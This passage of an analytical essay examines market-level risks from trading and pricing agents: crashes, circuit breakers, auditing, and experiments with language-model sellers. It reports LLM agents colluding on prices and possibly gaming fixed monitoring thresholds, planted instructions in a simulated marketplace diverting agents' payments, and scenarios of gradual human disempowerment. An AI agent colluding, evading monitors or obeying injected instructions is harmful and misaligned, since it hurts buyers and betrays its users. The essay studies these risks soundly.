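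One might expect the danger to come from so many clients relying on a few models. Kohli measures this by the number of truly independent opinions in the market:

*independent opinions = 1 / [(1 − h) × (r + (1 − r) × H)]*

Here *h* is the part of each view that comes from the client's own circumstances (set at 0.4), *r* is how much different companies' models have in common (0.48), and *H* is how concentrated the market for models is. One provider had about 80% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes *H* 0.66. With these values, the formula gives about 2.0, however many millions of clients there are. Even with a very large number of equally popular models, it would give only 3.5.

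But this lack of variety did not cause market-wide selling in the simulation. When the agents changed their minds together, they mostly moved money from one share to another, which affected those shares but not the market as a whole. The selling came from the risk checks. Many agents followed a rule that cuts a client's holdings when prices become more volatile:

*share of normal holdings to keep = target volatility / current volatility, up to 100%*

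If a client's volatility target is 12% and volatility jumps to 24%, the agent sells half of the client's shares. Every other agent that follows this rule also sells in response to the jump. Their selling raises volatility again, as in the liquidity cascades of earlier crashes.

The worst losses the agents caused were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those with older automatic advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client only monthly. Doubling the agents' share of the market made those losses about 40% larger. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with such agents managing 10% of the market, the fall was about 8.6 percentage points deeper.

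That last number depends on choices that Kohli made. The agents checked risk daily and completed their trades within a day, and firms could set either differently. Present use also appears to be far below 10%. In a March 2026 survey that Kohli cites, 22% of American investors used AI to help with portfolio decisions, but asking a chatbot for advice is very different from letting it sell half of one's shares. The finding about the cause is more reliable than the number because it agrees with what happened with portfolio insurance in October 1987.

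### Copying the crowd and reading the same news

Traders *herd* when they ignore their own information and copy others. Suppose a share will be worth either $0 or $100, with equal chances, and each trader gets a private tip that is right 70% of the time. The first trader buys, which reveals a good tip, and the price rises to $70. If the second trader's tip is bad, the two tips cancel out and the share is worth $50 on average, so the trader should sell. If the tip is good, the share is worth about $84, so the trader should buy. Either way, the second trader does better by following their own tip, because the price already reflects what the first trader knew. People in laboratory experiments nevertheless sometimes copy others.

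In 2025, the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their private information and herded less than people had. Prompts could still lead them to herd by explicitly guiding them towards the most profitable decision in settings where copying others was profitable.

Language models showed other human habits when Ouyang and Sui (2026) had them trade with one another in a simulated auction market. The agents expected recent price changes to continue, and they sold winning shares too soon and held losing ones too long. Their combined trading reproduced patterns from a well-known 1988 experiment on price bubbles with human traders. As with the pricing agents, the wording of the prompt affected the outcome, and targeted changes made the bubbles significantly larger or smaller.

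These results can both hold, since an agent can ignore what other traders do and still buy because a price is rising. Kohli cites evidence that language models extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as people do when forecasting.

The herding experiments also leave out shared information, which may matter most in a real market. The experimenters gave each trader a different private tip. Real trading agents would often read the same headlines, and Kohli cites a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' readings of market sentiment. Such agents could all sell within the same minute without copying one another.

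## Safeguards at the level of the market

If a thousand trading agents read the same headline and sell within the same minute, fixing one of them won't stop prices from falling, and there may be nothing wrong with any of them. A *market-level safeguard* is a rule about how programs interact that works without anyone having to identify a faulty program. It might halt all trading for a few minutes or determine which seller shoppers see first.

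### Halts and price bands

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses trading when prices move too far. The one US markets had in May 2010 did not trigger because it required a 10% fall in the Dow, which was down only about 9% at its low. Under the 2013 replacement, described in the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close before 3:25 pm, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. Halts under the old rule could last 30, 60 or 120 minutes, according to Cydney Posner's *New Market-Wide Circuit-Breaker Proposal*.

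Individual shares got their own protection sooner, in June 2010, when exchanges began pausing a share for five minutes after a sharp move. The pause came only after a trade had taken place at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy share. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a replacement called limit up-limit down, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). It blocks trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5% band, a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price does not move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

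Exchanges also banned stub quotes in December 2010. Market makers in the largest shares must now keep their quotes within 8% of the best price. Together, these rules would have prevented the one-cent trades of the flash crash. A share can still fall a long way, because the band follows the average down, but it falls more slowly, which gives buyers time to arrive.

The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index closed below the level at which trading had stopped on three of those days. A pause cannot reverse a fall that reflects bad news, and it delays anyone who urgently needs to sell.

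### The funds that lost their reference prices

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower and the new bands triggered 1,278 halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. SEC chair Mary Jo White said some of the products traded far below the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

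Part of the trouble came from another safeguard, the New York Stock Exchange's protections against extreme selling, which kept nearly half of the funds' securities from trading at the open. Suppose a fund holds two shares that each closed at $50. One opens at $47.50. The other has not opened, and traders think it is worth between $45 and $49. The fund is then worth between $92.50 and $96.50, and a cautious market maker will bid near the bottom of that range. If many sellers accept such bids, the fund's price falls out of its band and the fund stops trading too.

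This does not explain everything. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently, although all Nasdaq shares opened on time. And trading never halted in 80% of exchange-traded products. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy found that the pauses followed a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of liquidity, as in 2010.

Later amendments to the limit up-limit down plan, including one published in the Federal Register (2017), changed how trading restarts. They introduced automatic extensions of pauses, widened the range of permitted reopening prices, and required that traders receive the new price bands before trading resumes. The New York Stock Exchange also stopped accepting stop-loss orders, which removed one source of automatic selling.

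### A breaker that lasted four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5% move in the main index of large shares stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. On 7 January it hit the second limit within about two minutes of reopening after the 15-minute halt, so the session lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

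Traders who expect a halt can sell sooner because of it, which economists call the *magnet effect*. Someone who needs cash today and sees the index down 6% has to sell before a 7% fall triggers the halt. In the cascade formula, the effect raises *g*, the further fall that each 1% fall sets off, as the index nears the limit. The Chinese limits were only two percentage points apart, so sellers who had waited out the first halt had almost no room to sell before the second. The first two American limits are six points apart.

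The evidence from China suggests a magnet effect but does not prove it. Investors were also worried about the economy and the currency, and shares fell further later that month without the breaker. But the speed of the second fall on 7 January is hard to explain by news that arrived during the 15-minute pause.

### Floors and ceilings for repricing bots

Price limits stop spirals like that of *The Making of a Fly*, so a marketplace could require every seller who uses a repricing bot to set a maximum price as well as a minimum. The marketplace could also check each new price against those limits itself. This would protect sellers if their repricing software failed, as it did at RepricerExpress, which stored its clients' minimum prices in that same software.

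Sellers often forget to update fixed limits, so a marketplace might prefer a limit based on recent prices. Suppose it rejected any price more than 50% above the product's average over the previous 30 days. Bordeebook's price would have hit this limit within days, but a limit of this kind only slows a spiral, because rising prices also raise the average. In the long run the price could still have grown by about 2.8% a day, doubling every 25 days instead of every three.

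Price ceilings have little effect on prices that are high but not absurd, and they may give sellers a target. When Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a naive rule, both raised their prices to the maximum allowed and kept them there. A price floor that each seller sets from its own costs limits that seller's losses, but a common floor would stop sellers from competing below it. The Justice Department objected to RealPage's floors partly for this reason.

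### Rewarding sellers that cut prices

Collusion lasts only if undercutting is unprofitable, and an online marketplace can make undercutting more profitable. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) examines rules that give sellers more exposure to shoppers when they cut prices.

Suppose the site in Calvano's market shows shoppers only the cheaper of the two sellers, and picks one at random if their prices are equal. Two colluding sellers would do best at a price of about 1.80, and each would earn 0.276 a round on average. A seller that undercut slightly would earn 0.552 once, and then a price war would drive both prices down to cost. Colluding is at least as profitable as undercutting if the discount factor is at least 0.276 / 0.552, or 0.50. The threshold was 0.39 without the rule, so the rule makes collusion harder to sustain, but sellers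 with a discount factor of 0.95 could still collude.

A display rule that takes past prices into account can undermine collusion much more effectively. Suppose a seller that wins the display by cutting its price keeps it until the rival charges at least 0.30 less. The rival cannot go below its cost of 1 without losing money, so the first seller can hold the display at just under 1.30 and earn about 0.28 in every later round. That is slightly more than its share of the collusive profit, so even the threat of a permanent price war would not deter it from cutting its price, however patient the sellers are.

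Johnson and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion in theory. In their simulations with Q-learners, the marketplace could benefit both shoppers and itself, but sometimes only with rules that depended on past prices and treated sellers unequally. The drawbacks of such rules are that shoppers see fewer products and that a seller with a better but more expensive product may lose its place on the page. A marketplace can also misuse its control over placement, as the Federal Trade Commission alleges Amazon did against sellers who charged less on other sites.

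### Auditing prices for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit that checks a seller's behavior without reading its program. The seller passes if its swap regret shrinks towards zero. Swap regret is the profit the seller missed by not replacing some of its prices with better ones.

The auditor needs the seller's prices and sales, a plausible range for its costs, and a good estimate of what it would have sold at other prices. That estimate is the hardest to get. If two sellers' prices always moved together, their records would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are, as with the sellers in Hansen's simulations. A seller can solve this problem by varying its own price at random from time to time and recording the probabilities it used. This costs some profit, and small sellers might need a long time to collect enough sales.

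The audit's result depends on the sellers' costs as much as on demand. When both of Calvano's sellers charge 1.78 and their cost is 1, each could earn about 10% more by cutting its price, so an auditor who knows their cost would fail them. But if their cost were 1.35, charging 1.78 would be each seller's best reply to the other's price of 1.78. An auditor who considered that cost plausible would have to pass them both.

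Even with perfect data, the audit would pass some high prices.

| Seller | Possible gain against the rival's actual prices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Either of Hansen's sellers, both charging 0.80 | About a third | Fails |
| Slow seller facing an instant bot | An eighth | Fails |
| The instant bot | None | Passes |
| Seller that picks random prices to exploit a learner | More than double | Fails |
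| The learner it exploits | Almost none | Passes |
| Board-rental firm with many loyal customers, charging €36 | None | Passes |

Awkwardly, the slow seller fails the audit because the audit ignores how the bot would react to a price cut, while the seller that chose the faster software passes.

### Experiments with language-model sellers

A September 2026 experiment reported in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tested three safeguards on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in Calvano's market. The first was a sentence in the prompt warning that an antitrust regulator was watching. The second reduced the agents' profits when prices stayed high. The third added a seller that charged random prices close to 1.473, the competitive price for two sellers. These are the results with the prompt wording that stressed profitability:

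| Safeguard | Average price | Position between competitive (0) and monopoly (1) price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.508 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | 1.325 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty is modeled on how courts award damages. In each round, the simulation multiplies the amount by which the seller's price exceeds the competitive level by the quantity sold, and adds 15% of the result to a running total that otherwise shrinks by 10% a round. It then multiplies the total by a probability of detection, which rises when prices have been high for 25 rounds, and subtracts the result from the seller's profit.

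Under the penalty formula, some collusion would still have been more profitable than competing. Two agents that both held a price of 1.65 would each have kept about 26.9 a round after the penalty, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price. At the monopoly price they would have kept only 17.4. Prices nevertheless fell almost to the competitive level. The agents saw only their reduced profits and showed no clear sign of knowing about the penalty, so they may not have found the most profitable price, though agents that knew the formula might.

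The third seller lowered prices the most, but extra competition would lower prices even without collusion. With the third seller in the market, the competitive price for the two agents was only 1.389. The agents priced below that, which a regulator would not necessarily want. The experiment used seven runs of one model per condition, so it is better evidence for the ranking of the safeguards than for the exact sizes of their effects.

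*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate system in a market where two firms sell two goods and choose quantities instead of prices. Language models in this market tend to collude by dividing it, each concentrating on one good. The system used a *governance graph*, a public list of the penalties a firm can face and the evidence that triggers each one. A fixed program checked for signs of collusion, such as a firm dominating one good. It first warned the firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and could then suspend it. Firms whose behavior improved could earn relief from these penalties.

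The theory behind the system is that collusion stops when

*probability of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from colluding*

If colluding adds $300 to a firm's profit and the chance of a penalty is 40%, the penalty must cost at least $750.

The researchers ran 90 markets under each condition, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in mixed pairs. They graded collusion from 0 to 4.

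| Condition | Average grade | Severe collusion (grade 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.0 | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 1.8 | 5.6% |

The written ban barely helped, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The governance graph lowered the average grade in all six combinations of models, but the agents did not behave well from the start. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and had to intervene at least once in 81 of the 90 markets.

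The result has an important weakness because the grade measures how concentrated and specialised production is, which is largely what the system punished firms for. Agents that learned to stay just below the warning levels could collude in some other way and still get a good grade. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches for AI traders

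Bank of England officials discussed similar safeguards for financial markets several times in 2026. In April, the Bank told lawmakers that it was testing whether AI agents might herd and so deepen a sell-off, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee said the same month that firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole system, but that this could change quickly.

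The tests became part of *Project Logos* (2026), which the BIS launched in June with the Bank and Germany's Bundesbank. The researchers have language models manage portfolios in a simulated market, compare the models with rule-based programs, look for what makes the models act alike, and test interventions.

Deputy governor Sarah Breeden asked later that month whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives, and considered it unrealistic to have a person approve every action. Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that governor Andrew Bailey was calling for an AI kill switch by September.

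In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

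A kill switch that turns off certain programs while others keep trading could make a crash worse. Suppose AI agents post 60% of the bids in a market. Turning them off leaves 40% of the bids, so each sale moves the price about 2.5 times as far. If *g* was 0.3 before, it becomes 0.75, and an initial fall of 1% grows to 4% instead of 1.4%. Turning the agents off would help if they were doing most of the selling, so regulators would have to determine within seconds whether the agents were mainly supplying bids or mainly selling.

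Stopping the whole market avoids this problem, but a pause helps only if some participants behave differently afterwards. The wealth-management agents in Kohli's simulation sold because they followed a fixed rule to hold less when volatility rose. They would probably place much the same orders after a 15-minute halt.

### What counts as a normal price

Most of these safeguards compare prices with some idea of normal, and each can fail when that idea is wrong.

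| Safeguard | Compares the price with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | The last five minutes' average | A slow move takes the band with it |
| Ceiling on a repricing bot | The seller's limit or recent prices | High prices become normal |
| Penalty for overcharging | The competitive price | A wrong estimate punishes honest sellers or spares colluding ones |
| Regret audit | The best price given costs and demand | A generous range of costs excuses high prices |
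| Favouring price cutters | Other sellers' prices | Needs sellers willing to undercut |

Prices from a few minutes earlier are still a fair benchmark for detecting a sudden crash, but learned collusion has no such benchmark. Margins at German petrol stations began to rise about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing software, and no rule based on recent prices would have reacted. The governance graph also relied on a benchmark that is available only in a simulation. In the modelled market, a firm with unit costs of $40 would have 64% of sales against a rival with unit costs of $50, even without collusion. A regulator that did not know the costs could mistake this advantage for a division of the market.

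When nobody knows the competitive price, rules that favour price cutters or make it easier for new sellers to enter are safer than penalties, because they do not require an estimate of that price. Even after years of research, estimates of the overcharge from RealPage's software range from $25 to $70 a month per flat, so a penalty based on the overcharge could nearly triple depending on which estimate a court accepted.

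## The argument from these episodes to economies of AI agents

The programs behind the fly book and the flash crash each did one narrow job. AI agents can now search for products, compare offers, bargain and pay, sometimes dealing with another company's agent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another.

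People could build such an economy on purpose, for instance to test agents safely, or it could arise unplanned as more firms and households adopt agents. Its *permeability* is how easily events inside it affect the ordinary economy, and vice versa. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect an unplanned and highly permeable economy unless something changes. Agents would take part in the markets people already use, and a crash among the agents could spread to everyone else. No single company can prevent this, because permeability depends on how all the others connect their agents.

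### Bargaining between assistants

Trade between agents could benefit their users. Suppose one assistant holds a hotel reservation worth $20 to its user, and the same room is worth $60 to another assistant's user. If the second assistant buys the reservation for $40, each user gains $20.

Tomašev and colleagues expect assistants to bargain faster and faster to get better terms, much as high-frequency traders compete on speed. This competition can be wasteful. Suppose two assistants are bargaining over a total gain of $40, and either can win $8 more of it by spending an extra $5 on computing, unless the other does the same. If both do, they spend $10 between them and neither gets the extra $8.

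| Seller's assistant | Buyer's assistant | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal effort | Normal effort | $20 | $20 |
| Extra effort | Normal effort | $23 | $12 |
| Extra effort | Extra effort | $15 | $15 |

Extra effort by an assistant earns its user more whatever the other assistant does, so both assistants make the effort and both users end up with $15 instead of $20. Each assistant has served its user well, and neither intended the waste.

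Hammond, Chan and colleagues would call this *conflict*, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate (*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025). They distinguish it from *miscoordination*, in which agents fail to work together despite sharing a goal, and from *collusion*, in which agents cooperate although people want them to compete. Conditions such as private information, feedback loops and the difficulty of making credible promises can lead to any of these failures.

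### How much agents trade today

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, though some already traded assets worth millions of dollars. Google has since worked with over 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, to develop a payment protocol for agents. The protocol reflects what these companies expect, but it isn't evidence of how much agents buy.

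In November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that traders did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Major banks had, however, found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable proof that the customers had authorised them.

Barr also warned that agents might notice a bank in difficulty and move their users' deposits at once. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in deposits and can raise $200 million in cash within a day. If people withdraw 2% of the deposits a day, the bank has ten days to find more money. If agents control 30% of the deposits and all react within an hour, the bank has to pay out $300 million, which is more than it can raise in time. The agents may then bring down a bank that could have survived, even though each acted to protect its user's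 savings.

If agents controlled only 10% of deposits, the same bank could cover all their withdrawals. Agents are probably not used widely enough today to cause such a run. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical obstacles and depositors' habit of leaving their money where it is.

Regulators' general concern about AI is weak evidence about AI agents. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a risk to the financial system, but the worries it lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in their earnings.

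### A simulated market for meals and contractors

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that Microsoft researchers built, where agents act for both customers and businesses. The researchers tested it with 33 customers and 99 businesses, and again with 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer's agent received a request for one to three items and one or two extra features, such as outdoor seating. It then searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

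They measured how much each customer gained:

*gain = value of the request, if the purchase meets all of it − price paid*

They set the value of a complete order at twice the average price of the items. If the dishes cost $11 on average, a complete order is worth $22. A restaurant that provides everything for $12 leaves the customer $10 better off. A restaurant that charges $9 but lacks the outdoor seating leaves the customer $9 worse off, because a partial match has no value.

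With an ordinary keyword search, agents built on the leading models did better than a buyer who knew every menu and price but not the extra features. When the search gave them the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Talking to the businesses' agents evidently helped them learn things the listings left out.

When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

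Every model also accepted the first offer it received in 60–100% of cases. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 was choosing among contractors, but the model still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses might then gain more from replying quickly than from improving their service or cutting prices.

Customers gained less when the lists were longer, which is better evidence of harm than these percentages, because the percentages do not measure how much customers lost. The researchers used three identical businesses to test whether an agent's choice depended on the order of search results. In the other test, if the offers were equally good, customers lost nothing when the agent took the first one.

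The businesses in the simulation also did not learn from experience, so the researchers could not observe a race to reply first. Such a race would depend on how agents respond to one another, but it would start from a malfunction, because the customers' agents were supposed to look for the lowest price. The experiment is therefore better evidence about agents that serve their users badly than about harm caused by faithful ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may compare offers more carefully. Andon Labs' vending-machine games use much newer models but have only a few sellers at a single location.

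### From four premises to a conclusion

The case for worrying about faithful agents too runs as follows:

1. In the earlier episodes, programs that served their owners produced harm that nobody chose.
2. The harm came from the way the programs interacted.
3. Economies of AI agents will have the same features, including speed, mutual response and shared models.
4. The things that ended the episodes, such as a trading pause, a person who noticed, cancelled trades or a court, will be weaker there.

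Therefore, making each agent faithful to its owner is not enough to prevent serious harm.

The hotel assistants are enough to establish the conclusion if it means only that faithful agents *can* produce a bad joint result. Hammond and colleagues make the same point about *aligned* AI systems, meaning those that act according to the values and preferences of the person or organisation they work for. They cite theoretical work in which capable, aligned agents with almost identical goals still produce disastrous outcomes.

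The more important claim is that agent economies are *likely* to cause serious harm unless someone also governs how the agents interact. It depends on all four premises, and real cases matter much more to it.

### Cases that somebody designed

Several of the best-known episodes are poor examples of harm that nobody chose. Amazon allegedly used Project Nessie to raise prices, sellers who reset their prices hope that rivals will follow, and RealPage may have built higher rents into its software. Few cases remain once these are excluded. The runaway price of the fly book did almost no harm. The flash crash did serious damage, and the higher margins at German petrol stations are also an example of unchosen harm if the pricing programs learned to avoid price wars.

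People also study these episodes because they went wrong. Programs trade and set prices constantly, usually without incident, so a handful of famous failures cannot show how often programs that follow their instructions cause harm. This is a strong objection to any forecast based on these cases.

The designed cases still matter to the argument because a manipulator can exploit programs that work perfectly. For example, when a bot follows Amazon's price upwards, no deception is involved, because the price it copies is real.

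That differs from the tricks Bansal and colleagues tried. In their simulation, some businesses added fake awards to their descriptions, or false emergency messages telling agents to avoid competitors. GPT-4o and two smaller models often fell for them, and hidden instructions sometimes diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. Better agents can solve that problem, but an agent that can't be fooled could still respond to a rival's genuine price increase by raising its own price.

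### Agents that can reason and negotiate

A reasoning agent might avoid failures that simple rules produce. A language model would probably stop if it detected that it was about to list a textbook for $1 million. Even a price limit in one bookseller's program would have prevented the spiral, so the crude rules are arguably as much to blame as their interaction.

Reasoning helps most when an agent can see that its own action is a mistake. It helps less when each agent is already making its best choice. Suppose prices are falling and ten market makers have to decide whether to keep bidding. Each that stays earns $0.5 million if enough others stay, and loses $3 million if they leave. An agent that leaves earns nothing. If *p* is the probability that enough others stay, staying pays only when

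0.5*p* > 3(1 − *p*)

or when *p* is above about 86%. A clever agent that is 80% confident will withdraw, although all ten would do better if they stayed.

The market makers could solve the problem with a binding promise to keep bidding. Language-model agents can at least propose one, which the programs of 2010 could not. But they would have to reach an agreement quickly enough, and others would have to believe it. Sellers could also use binding promises to keep prices high, as the agents in several vending-machine games tried to do.

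Some models cooperate more readily than others. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents repeatedly chose whether to help one another when doing so left them worse off, and later generations inherited successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 groups started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. The most cooperative agents might be preferable in a market crash, but the result does not show whether they would also join a cartel.

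The best support for the objection is that Claude Opus 5.5 consistently rejected collusion in Andon Labs' games. An agent can apparently earn money for its owner while refusing to fix prices. Such refusals would remove explicit cartels, but a market maker would still not know whether other market makers were about to leave.

### Agents that differ from one another

A large group of agents is dangerous if they all react the same way. Barr said that traders who rely on a few AI models, trained on overlapping data, could respond alike to new information. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England gave a similar warning in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). There may be few models to choose from because, as Hammond and colleagues explain, the best ones cost so much to train that only a few companies can build them.

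But agents built on different models often behave differently, and two copies of one model may have different instructions, data and goals. In the Microsoft market, Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business it was offered, but most others contacted few. One small Qwen model chose the third business on the list more than half the time, while the leading models showed almost no preference. New developers have also entered with cheaper models, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge.

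This variety helps only if the agents differ in the behavior that causes the harm. The models in the Microsoft market differed in many ways, but all favoured the first offer. Similarly, two trading agents might disagree about every share and still both sell when volatility doubles. Kohli's simulated wealth managers caused market-wide selling through shared risk rules rather than shared opinions.

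Some emergent outcomes also don't require similar programs. The two booksellers' bots followed different rules, and so did the main programs in the flash crash. The premise about agent economies is therefore stronger if it relies on agents responding to one another and treats shared models as something that can make matters worse.

Shared models make failures harder to notice. When one agent checks another's work, a person may find their agreement reassuring, but two agents built on the same model can make the same mistake. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that this kind of failure can look exactly like genuine agreement. Firms with different models may also depend on the same supplier of computing or data. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that common technologies and providers were deepening the connections between financial institutions.

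### Pauses, corrections and courts

The earlier episodes ended, or became less harmful, for quite different reasons.

| Episode | What ended or limited it | What this required |
|---|---|---|
| Fly book | Somebody noticed, and later one seller had no stock | An obviously absurd price |
| Flash crash | A five-second pause, new buyers and cancelled trades | Exchanges that could stop trading and identify the bad trades |
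| RealPage | Lawsuits and settlements | People who could claim a loss, and documents |
| German petrol stations | Nothing by the end of 2018 | |

Agents that bargain in private would have no exchange to pause their trading and no public price for an outsider to notice. Mistaken deals could also be harder to reverse. Cancelling a share trade returns the money to one side and the shares to the other, but if a seller's agent has already spent the money on a delivery van, cancelling the sale only moves the loss to someone else.

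The objection is that markets have adapted before. US exchanges changed their rules soon after the flash crash, and central banks are testing AI agents before any comparable accident has occurred. Agents may also leave better evidence than older programs did. Investigators can read an agent's email proposing a minimum price, whereas a Q-learner leaves only a table of numbers.

In Microsoft's design, one central system handles every search, message and payment, so its operator could stop the whole market. A large online marketplace could do the same for agents that use it. The premise that no one could stop the market is more convincing for agents that deal directly with one another across many companies and countries.

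Two problems would remain even in a central marketplace. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often have to set up protections beforehand. Hammond and colleagues explain that the law may also hold no one responsible if neither an agent's developer nor its user intended the harm or should reasonably have expected it. A court would have to settle this for each agent before dividing the blame among them.

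The fourth premise is therefore partly a prediction about rules that governments and companies have not yet written. It could be true of agent economies in their first years and become false later, as it did for stock exchanges after the reforms that followed 2010. Later rules would not help, however, if an early failure did damage that nobody could repair.

### Serving more than the owner

Someone could accept all four premises and still hope to solve the problem by aligning each agent individually. Hammond and colleagues note that some writers use "alignment" in a broader sense that also requires an AI system to do what is good for people in general. An agent aligned in that sense would refuse to join a cartel even if its owner would profit.

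The broader goal works less well when an agent cannot predict the effects of its action. A saver's agent that moves $5,000 out of a troubled bank has almost no effect on the bank. If it leaves the money there for everyone's sake while other agents withdraw, its user may lose access to the savings and the bank may fail anyway. Deposit insurance deals with this better than generosity does, because an agent has less reason to withdraw when its user's money is safe.

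A program's loyalty to its owner can even be part of the problem. Learned collusion harms buyers because each seller's program is good at earning money for the seller. Making the program serve its owner better would not correct this, and might raise prices further.

### From market accidents to lost control

Some researchers go much further and argue that people could gradually lose control over the economy, or over society as a whole. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how this might happen without a sudden attack by a hostile AI. Machine learning is especially good at achieving goals that people can measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than the crimes it prevents, and a powerful system told to reduce reported crimes might discourage people from reporting them.

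In Christiano's account, people at first correct such problems by choosing better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for human reasoning to correct, so people hand that task to AI systems, which also pursue measurable goals. Companies keep reporting profits and governments keep reporting progress, but the reported figures become worse and worse measures of what people wanted.

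The fly book is a very small example of this gap. Bordeebook's program followed its pricing rule perfectly, although the seller presumably wanted to sell a book. Christiano, however, presents his scenario as a result of failing to make AI systems try to do what people want, so it is a poor illustration of what would happen if each agent were faithful to people's wishes as well as their instructions.

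*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) comes closer to the argument from the episodes. Critch tells stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, but no single person or machine is the cause. In one of them, companies automate their management and trade more and more with other automated companies. Together they form a *production web* that supplies everything it needs, including materials, machines and energy. The web eventually uses up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

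Competition drives the process whichever companies take part. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One automates its decisions and grows by 8% a year, while the other has people approve every major decision and grows by 5%. The second company's share of their combined business falls from 50% to 36% after 20 years and to about 20% after 50 years, so human approval covers less and less of that business without anyone having to decide to remove it.

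One objection to Critch's story is that an automated company could join the production web, work as efficiently as the others and pass on its profits while remaining fully aligned with its shareholders. Those shareholders need farmland and drinking water too, so it is not obvious when the company would start acting against their interests. The best reply is that each company, like a factory that pollutes a shared river, causes only a small part of the damage and would lose business if it alone stopped. But governments regulate polluters, so the story also requires governments to fail.

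Kulveit and colleagues address that step in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. A government that needs taxes from workers has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI does the work and provides the tax revenue, that reason weakens, and the institutions that should correct the economy also depend less on the public. The paper quotes an earlier warning by Critch and Russell about "a gradual handing-over of control from humans to AI systems", driven by pressure to work faster and to prefer automated trading partners.

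The episodes support parts of these accounts by showing that programs can produce a joint result that none of their owners wanted and that competition rewards speed. But none of them is an example of people permanently losing the power to intervene. In each case, people still owned the programs and could switch them off, and someone outside the feedback loop could step in, as new buyers did in the flash crash.

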